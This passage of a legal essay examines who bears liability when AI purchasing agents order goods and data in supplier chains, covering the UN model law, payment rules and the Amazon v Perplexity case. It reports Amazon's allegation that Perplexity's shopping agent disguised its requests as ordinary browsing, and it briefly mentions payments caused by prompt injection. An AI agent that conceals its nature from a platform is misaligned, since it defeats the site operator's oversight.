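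"The person who uses the system" could be hard to identify. One company may have trained the model behind the chair maker's agent, and another may run the agent for thousands of customers. The purpose in question is making a contract, so the user is probably the chair maker, which wants the report. This is less obvious if the company running the agent chooses the suppliers, takes a commission from them and pays from a shared wallet.

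Few countries, if any, seem to have enacted the model law. UNCITRAL's (2026) status table of 1 September has columns for eleven model laws but none for this one, which suggests, but does not prove, that there were no enactments to record. UNCITRAL's (2026) report on 2025 lists six enactments of model laws that year, all of older ones on electronic commerce, transferable records and insolvency. Enactments may follow, because the Commonwealth has a model law to help its members adopt the newer UN texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. For now, the UN text mainly shows what trade lawyers could agree on, and perhaps no court has to apply it.

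### The wrong dataset for $5,000

Suppose the chair maker now wants a report on office furniture across Europe. Her agent hires a research company's agent for a fixed price of $7,000, paid in advance. To write the report, the research agent buys a $5,000 dataset from a data company, but it picks the one on household furniture, which is useless for the job.

| Hop | What happens | Who has a contract with whom |
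|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner gives her agent the task | The chair company with the provider of its agent |
| 2 | Her agent orders the report for $7,000 | The chair company with the research company |
| 3 | The research agent orders the dataset for $5,000 | The research company with the data company |

The data company delivered what the research agent ordered, so it keeps the money, and the research company bears the loss from its agent's mistake. The research company cannot reject the order on the grounds that its agent placed it alone. It still owes the chair company a report on office furniture, and if the right table also costs $5,000, it will spend $10,000 on data for a job that pays $7,000.

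The owner is not a party to any of these contracts. She acted for her company, so the company is the party even in the order closest to her. If she had ordered the report privately, she would be a party at the second hop but still not at the third. Each contract creates duties between the parties who made it, and at the third hop the data company agreed to supply the research company, whatever the research company's reasons for ordering.

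Who bears the loss depends heavily on where the mistake occurred.

| What went wrong | Who broke a contract | Where the loss usually ends up |
|---|---|---|
| The research agent chose household data although the order said "office furniture" | Nobody yet, if the research company buys the right table in time | The research company |
| The chair maker's agent left out the word "office" | Nobody | The chair company, which pays for a report it can't use |
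| The data company labelled a household table as office data | The data company | The data company, if the research company claims its money back |
| The research company goes bankrupt before delivering | The research company | The chair company, which has already paid |

When the chair maker's agent leaves out a word, her company might try to recover the money from the agent's provider. Its chances depend on the subscription terms, and software companies commonly cap or exclude liability for this kind of loss. She can't sue the data company for breach of contract in any of these cases, and claims outside contract law rarely cover a purely financial loss.

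The contracts would be different if the research company bought the data on the chair company's behalf. An authorized intermediary can create a contract directly between its client and a seller. In common-law countries such as the US and England, this can happen even if the seller has never heard of the client. American agency law treats a program as an instrument, so the AI systems don't count as intermediaries in this sense, but the companies that use them can. If the chair maker had let her suppliers spend from her budget, her company might therefore owe the data company $5,000. That would depend on how much authority her company gave the suppliers, and a mandate or a signed delegation record could be useful evidence.

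### Orders that the seller should have questioned

Attribution would be harsh if a seller could profit from an obvious malfunction, so the model law includes an optional exception, article 8. It bars the seller from relying on an order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The exception would probably apply if the research agent ordered the same $5,000 table forty times in a minute. It would not cover a single order for the wrong table, because that looks like any other sale to the data company.

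If the seller is also software, somebody has to decide what the seller "knew". Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades once it noticed. The court ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel them. To decide whether the seller had known about the buyer's mistake, it examined what the programmer had known when writing the program. That approach suited a deterministic program, but the people who write instructions for a language model may have no idea what it will do with an unusual order, so what they knew months earlier is little help in judging the sale. A court could instead ask what the selling company should have noticed, which article 8 would permit.

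### When the customer did not approve the payment

A buyer who has to honour a contract may still want her bank to reverse the payment. Payment law protects consumers strongly against thieves, but less against their own agents.

In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if another person started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A customer who loses her card and reports it within two business days of noticing owes at most $50. But if she gave someone the means of access to her account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. This exclusion applies if an AI agent counts as someone she gave access to, and if the agent is only a tool, she made the transfer herself. Either way, she would probably have to pay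 for its honest mistake.

A payment caused by prompt injection is harder to classify. The attacker resembles someone who has stolen a card, but the customer chose the agent that made the payment and gave it access to her account. The wording of Regulation E, which is much older than such attacks, could support treating the payment as either authorized or unauthorized. The chair company would not be protected in either case, because the regulation does not cover business accounts.

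In the EU, the payment services directive of 2015 generally requires banks to use strong customer authentication before an online payment goes through. The customer must prove her identity with two of three things: something she knows, such as a password, something she has, such as a phone, or a physical feature, such as a fingerprint. Her approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. These rules work when she approves the purchase of a $60 table of sales figures herself, but they don't fit a purchase for which an agent will choose the seller while she is asleep.

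Banks can skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30. They must require it again once the payments since the last authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. A thousand terminology checks at 4 cents each would fit within the €100 limit, but a bank that counts payments would require authentication again after five. If a payment turns out to be unauthorised and the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently.

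The directive also covers some payments that the customer did authorise. If she agreed to let a seller collect money without fixing the exact amount, and the seller took more than she could reasonably have expected, she can ask for a refund within eight weeks. This rule comes closest to protecting someone who signed a broad permission without foreseeing what would follow. But it doesn't cover purchases that are surprising for reasons other than the amount. Banks may also exclude it in their contracts with businesses.

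Settled stablecoin payments have no chargebacks. If the research company paid for its dataset with USDC through x402, it can ask the data company for a refund or sue, but no bank can reverse the transfer. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed an interpretation of Regulation E that would have covered consumer payments in stablecoins, but it withdrew the proposal that May. Paying by card might not have helped much with this mistake either, because chargebacks work best when a seller delivers nothing or something other than what the buyer ordered, and the data company correctly filled a mistaken order.

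### Amazon against Perplexity

The most prominent recent court case on shopping agents concerns access to a website, not who has to pay for an order. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can log into a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It claimed that the agent disguised its requests as ordinary browsing, broke Amazon's terms of service and put account data at risk, and that Perplexity ignored repeated demands to stop.

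In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. She found that Perplexity had probably violated computer-fraud laws by entering password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. The ban never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

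On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may lawfully enter online platforms. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person" under the statute and held that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also thought a ban would harm consumer choice and hold back a young technology. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

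The word "tool" matches the drafters' comments on UETA, and the result is consistent with attributing the agent's actions to the user. But the reasoning depended partly on Comet's design. The agent's instructions went to the customer's own device, which then contacted Amazon. Many purchasing agents run on their provider's servers and contact sellers from there, so a court could treat the provider as the one accessing the seller's systems. The ruling also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on its computer-fraud claims. The case has returned to the lower court, and Amazon can still pursue contract and tort claims.

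The ruling is mildly good news for the chair maker on access to shops. But if her agent is her tool when it enters a shop, her company will find it hard to avoid responsibility for a wrong order by arguing that the agent was a separate party.

### Is there a gap in responsibility?

Lawyers who think existing law is enough can point out that someone was legally responsible at each step of the $5,000 mistake. Commerce has always involved chains of suppliers. If a sawmill sends a furniture factory the wrong wood, the factory claims against the sawmill, and the factory's customers claim against the factory. Each company chose its supplier and can set limits on its own agent, so it is best placed to prevent mistakes and insure against them. Making the person who placed the first order, such as a chair maker, answer for every later order would punish her for the practices of companies she has never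 heard of.

A California law in force since January 2026 also bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Similarly, under Article 10 of the model law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party for breaking a legal rule.

Contracts can fill in details that statutes leave open. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for companies that trade through automated systems. The European Law Institute (ELI) had not yet approved the May 2026 draft, though it adopted rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025.

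The best argument for a gap is that liability can shrink at each step even when every contract is valid. Suppose the confusion over fire-resistant foam forces the chair company to take back 500 chairs, at a cost of $50,000. The translation company's terms cap its liability at the $36 fee, and the terminology service's terms cap its own at 4 cents. If the chair company wins its case, it gets $36, and the terminology service, which made the mistake, pays at most 4 cents.

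Defenders of existing law can reply that a low price justifies a low cap, and that the chair company could have had an expert confirm the fire grade. That is a good answer when someone has considered the risk, but it is weaker here because the company's agent accepted the cap, perhaps without showing it to anyone, and section 14 still makes the terms binding. People also accept terms they haven't read, but an agent can do so with forty new suppliers in an afternoon.

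A second argument concerns claims for damages outside contract law, which often require proof that somebody was careless. If three well-tested agents produce a harmful result that none of their makers could have predicted, a court may find that nobody was careless. In a draft guide for countries that want to enact the model law, UNCITRAL acknowledges that it may be hard to trace an autonomous system's output to the will of a particular party. Attribution solves this problem for the contract by removing the need to find that will, but it doesn't establish that anyone was careless.

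The more serious gap is practical, because a court can hold the user of a system responsible only if the claimant can find the user. A seller paid through plain x402 may be identifiable only by a wallet address and a website, and even a known company may be a shell with no money. An agent whose wallet key sits inside a protected chip, as with Spore.fun's agents, may have a developer who launched it but no obvious user at the time of a particular sale. Making the agent a legal person would help its customers only if it held enough money to pay them and somebody could freeze its wallet.

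Existing law therefore seems adequate when every company in the chain is identifiable and solvent, which is probably true of most commercial purchases worth suing over. It is inadequate when sellers are anonymous or when a tiny order leads to large harm. Requiring sellers to identify themselves, or to carry insurance for certain uses, would address these cases more directly than a new theory of who the buyer is.

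The power to stop the work, the other half of answerability, is divided between the companies in the same way as the contracts. The chair company can switch off its own agent and refuse to place new orders, but it can't switch off the research company's agent. The research company can do that, and a court could order it to, but an order already placed with the data company wouldn't automatically be cancelled if the owner changed her mind or her company went bankrupt.

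The law ensures that some party, often a company, is responsible for each order in these chains, but that does not mean a human requested it. The data seller has to pay for whatever its forecasting agent orders, even if its directors never learn of the order.
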